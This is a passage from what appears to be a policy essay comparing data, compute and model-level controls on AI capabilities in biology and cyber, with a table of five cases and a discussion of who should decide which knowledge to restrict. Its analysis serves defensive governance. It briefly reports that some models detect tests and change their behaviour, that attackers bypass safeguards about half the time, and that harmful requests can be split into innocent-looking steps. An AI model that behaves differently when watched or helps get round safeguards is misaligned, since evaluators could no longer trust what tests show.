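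- Data is often non-excludable, because its owner can't keep people out once it is online. A licence or background check works only before publication.
- Copies are perfect and cost almost nothing. If a government seizes 99 of a developer's 100 chips, the developer has 1% of its computing power left. If it deletes 99 of 100 copies of a file, the developer has the whole file.
- Data is easy to conceal. A collection the size of Roland and colleagues' virology papers, about 40 million tokens, would take up perhaps 200 megabytes, which fits on any phone. Encryption would hide its contents from an inspector who found it.
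- Outsiders can tamper with data. Anyone who can edit a website that developers crawl can add harmful text to it, so even a developer that follows the rules may end up training on hazardous material.

Unlike most training data, new laboratory measurements are about as easy to control as chips until someone releases them. Few laboratories can produce them, the work is expensive, and the file starts out in one place. This is why Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict only newly created data.

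Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that scarcity could also make general text easier to regulate, because developers may run out of suitable public data between 2026 and 2032. A government that controlled access to more data could then slow the growth of the largest models. But this would limit the scale of AI in general rather than capabilities in any particular dangerous subject, and synthetic data could replace some of the data the government withheld.

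Compute controls also have weaknesses. An auditor can send a cryptographic challenge to a random chip and treat a late reply as a sign that the chip is busy with an undeclared run. This protects the company's secrets because the auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing, but it also means the auditor can't tell a model learning virology from one learning French. Hausenloy and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet reliably monitor how chips are used once a data centre has them. Belfield acknowledges that compute controls would be much less attractive if larger training runs stopped producing better models, if algorithms became much more efficient, or if developers learned to spread training over many small sites.

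Researchers also disagree about whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Hausenloy and colleagues say it must fall steadily, because better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computing power. Belfield says it is meant to rise, so that it covers only a few leading systems. Each is right for a different goal. A regulator that wants to watch the leading companies needs a rising threshold, while one that wants to catch every model able to design a virus needs a falling one. A falling threshold would eventually cover universities and small companies, so compute control would lose its main advantage of affecting only a few developers.

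### What tests of the finished model can and can't show

A test of the finished model measures the ability itself, whether the model learned to write malware from hacking forums, ordinary code, another model's output or rewards for breaking into practice servers. Several large developers base their safety policies on this idea. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they commit to adding security, restrictions on use and monitoring if a model can give novices meaningful help with a biological or chemical weapon. In 2025 several companies added such safeguards because they couldn't rule out that further testing would show a model could give this help.

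The drawback is that nobody can run the test until the model exists, and by then somebody could steal it. Belfield gives this as the reason governments use compute thresholds. They would rather regulate abilities directly, but they often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release.

Tests also establish only the minimum a model can do. A model that fails to complete an attack on a practice network may still be capable of it, because the testers may have used poor prompts or given it the wrong tools. Some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A model may also become more capable after the test if someone gives it better software tools or more time to reason.

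The safeguards applied after a worrying test result are imperfect too. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of fifty attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. They also warn that fragile measures such as unlearning can create unjustified confidence and lead companies to release models they otherwise wouldn't.

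### Five cases

The value of each type of control depends on who has the model, how large it is, and how closely the dangerous ability is tied to a particular kind of data.

| Case | Control | What it can reveal | What it can prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier model | Data | Subjects in the training data, if the developer opens its records | Learning of some specialised facts | Skills learned from reward or related subjects; facts supplied by users |
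| | Compute | Size, place and date of the training run | Large runs without approval | What the model learned; gains after training |
| | Model | Abilities that testers manage to bring out | Much ordinary misuse | Hidden abilities; persistent attackers |
| Open-weight release | Data | As above | Some dangerous knowledge in the download | Later fine-tuning on the missing data |
| | Compute | The original run, if it was large | An unapproved original run | Almost all fine-tuning |
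| | Model | Abilities before release | Release of a model that fails its tests | Most use after release |
| Small biological model | Data | Who asked for restricted data | Training on new, restricted measurements | Data already public |
| | Compute | Usually nothing | Very little | Most such models |
| | Model | Accuracy on tasks involving viruses | Release, or misuse of a hosted tool | Tools that nobody tests; downloaded copies |
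| Cyber ability | Data | Malware collections and hacking exercises | Learning of some specialised techniques | Skill built on ordinary programming |
| | Compute | Size of the training run | Large runs without approval | Whether the model can hack |
| | Model | Success in realistic attacks | Some misuse of a hosted model | Attacks split into harmless-looking steps |
| Uncooperative developer | Data | Purchases from vendors that keep records | Access to data that isn't yet public | Scraped, copied and synthetic data |
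| | Compute | Chip sales and large data centres | Large runs, if suppliers withhold chips | Small runs; chips it already has |
| | Model | What outsiders can test after release | Very little | Models it keeps to itself |

The company behind a closed frontier model keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can update its safeguards, suspend accounts and limit the riskiest abilities to approved users. Model-level controls therefore provide most of the protection. A compute threshold is still useful because a government can use it to learn that a new model is coming. Data filtering helps when a user gets past the safeguards, since the user still can't extract a fact that the model never learned and can't work out.

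**An open-weight release.** Once people have the weights, the developer can't monitor them or withdraw the model. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder both to prevent and to trace. Compute thresholds don't help with fine-tuning. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The long attack by O'Brien and colleagues, with 300 million tokens and 6.9 billion parameters, would therefore have taken:

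6 × 6,900,000,000 × 300,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is about 1/800,000 of the EU's threshold. Filtering is most valuable for open-weight models, because every copy also lacks the removed knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlights this use of data curation, saying that it can help produce open-weight models that lack harmful capabilities and resist harmful fine-tuning. But an attacker who has the removed data can still train the model on it. Open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025, so restrictions on a closed model may help for only a few months before a similar open one appears.

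The case for data controls is strongest for small biological models. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that computing power and programming skill are now widely available, whereas good biological data takes money and expertise to produce. Model-level controls are rare in this field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that 23% of the best-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those were fully open-source. Only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

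However, Bloomfield and colleagues report a result that poses a problem for their scheme. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on the sequences of viruses that infect people made it better at predicting which SARS-CoV-2 variants would escape immunity, so the model learned about a BDL-3 trait from BDL-1 data.

A compute threshold could cover some of these models if it were much lower. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to know whether their training data was mainly biological sequences to apply it, so even this compute rule depended on a rough data tag.

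Data controls are least effective at limiting cyber ability. A developer could remove malware and descriptions of known attacks from the training data, but finding and exploiting a flaw in a program draws on the same knowledge as writing and fixing programs. Removing that knowledge would make the model far less useful to programmers and network defenders. Testing a model reveals much more about this ability than examining its training data. AAP reports that an AI agent ranked in the top 5% of entrants at a large cybersecurity contest in 2025, a result no one could have predicted from a list of training documents. After testing, a company can watch for suspicious use and give verified defenders more access. Attackers may still get help by dividing a job into small requests that each look innocent.

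Data tags and model tests both require the developer's cooperation, since the developer must apply the tags and share the model. Compute controls can still work when a developer refuses, because they act on suppliers. Under one scheme Belfield explores, a country without certified rules for frontier AI couldn't import advanced chips.

Controls on a model's use offer little help against a hostile government. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI systems in use. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already sell, but none was adequate against a capable state running its own model. These ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, since a second rater checked only seven.

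Chip controls also fail if an uncooperative developer wants only a small biological model. Guarding new laboratory data at its source may then be the only useful measure left, but it also fails if the developer can do its own experiments.

### Replacing, relieving or adding to other controls

People who favour data controls make three different claims about them, and the evidence for one doesn't carry over to the others.

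The strongest claim for data controls is that they can replace compute and model controls. Gupta and colleagues come closest to making it. They call thresholds on compute and model size a mistaken focus, but their evaluation framework tests models as well as data. Frazier and Reddie concede that any effective system will probably combine several approaches. Data controls clearly can't replace the others for limiting cyber ability or for restraining developers who refuse to cooperate. Replacement is most plausible for small biological models, but mainly because few other controls on them exist.

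A more modest claim is that data controls reduce how much compute and model controls need to do. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that if the data needed for harmful fine-tuning were secure, some open models would need less complicated safeguards. The comparison Ziosi and colleagues draw with inherently safe design is appealing for the same reason. If data controls reliably removed the hazard, there would be less need for guards and warnings, which can fail or be ignored.

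Ziosi and colleagues list this as an open problem. Data controls seem to work for some abilities and not for others, so a developer can't assume they should take priority over other controls. It has to show that they worked for each category, which it can only do by testing the finished model. Filtering might therefore let a developer relax some of its monitoring, but it wouldn't save much testing. A developer that cut back on testing because it had filtered its data would lose its best way of finding out whether the filter had failed.

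The third claim is that data controls add a useful layer to other safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends "defence-in-depth", or combining several imperfect safeguards. It lists data curation among them, while noting problems with errors and scaling. It similarly notes that monitoring hardware can show what is running on chips but can't detect every threat. Hausenloy and colleagues also present data rules as a complement to compute rules and evaluations.

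An additional safeguard helps most if it fails for different reasons from the existing ones. Suppose attackers get past a model's refusals half the time, and a model trained on filtered data then answers a dangerous question correctly one time in five. If these chances are independent, the attack succeeds one time in ten. A second refusal filter might add much less protection, because the same wording could defeat both. But data filtering no longer helps if the user can give the model the papers removed from its training data, and the attack then succeeds about half the time.

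### Who should decide which knowledge to restrict

A compute threshold applies equally to models trained on virology and on poetry, so nobody has to decide which knowledge is dangerous. A data rule is harder to defend politically because someone has to choose which subjects a model may not learn, and people disagree about who should have that power.

At present, developers mostly decide for themselves. They know their data and can act quickly, but they have a commercial interest in what they decide and don't have to explain it. Bloomfield and colleagues object to leaving these choices to individual companies working in isolation. Ansari cites a similar complaint that the EU's AI Act leaves much of the job of defining risk to private companies.

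Hausenloy and colleagues would put government safety agencies in charge of filtering criteria. These agencies are more accountable than companies, at least in a democracy, but a system built to remove pathogen data can just as easily remove other data. China's standard already calls for AI providers to screen their training data for political content.

Bloomfield and colleagues want their Pathogen Data Board to be neutral, neither hostile to scientists nor made up of the people who fund them, partly because some scientists suspected NIH committees of refusing access to genetic data to block research the committees disliked. Bloomfield and colleagues also say governments should be wary of restricting data because free expression matters.

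*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) argues that the people who wrote the text on the internet have no say in how companies use it. One person who withholds their writing has no bargaining power, because a model barely changes without it. The paper proposes a national data trust, run by trustees who represent a wide range of views and report regularly to the legislature. The trust would collect data from the internet, license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue, and check that they used no other data.

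The trust's aims are mainly economic, such as supporting artists and people who lose their jobs to AI. But a trust that controlled most training data could also decide which subjects to license, or require more safeguards for some than for others. It would face the usual problem that developers can copy public web pages without asking, which Chan and colleagues suggest addressing with a mix of verification, incentives and possible regulation.

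Neither experts nor public representatives seem sufficient alone to decide which data to restrict. A panel of ordinary citizens would need technical advice on whether a particular dataset would help someone make a virus more transmissible. But virologists have no special authority to decide for everyone else how much vaccine research to give up for a small reduction in the risk of a pandemic, because that is a question of values. People in other countries would have even less influence, although they may use the same models.

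Restrictions on data are harder for the public to notice than other restrictions. When a model refuses a question, the user knows and can complain. But a model that never learned the subject may give a wrong answer, as Rathi and Radford's filtered models often did, and the user wouldn't know that someone had chosen to withhold the knowledge, or whom to ask for it. Developers could at least publish the broad categories they remove and train their models to tell users when a question falls into one of them.
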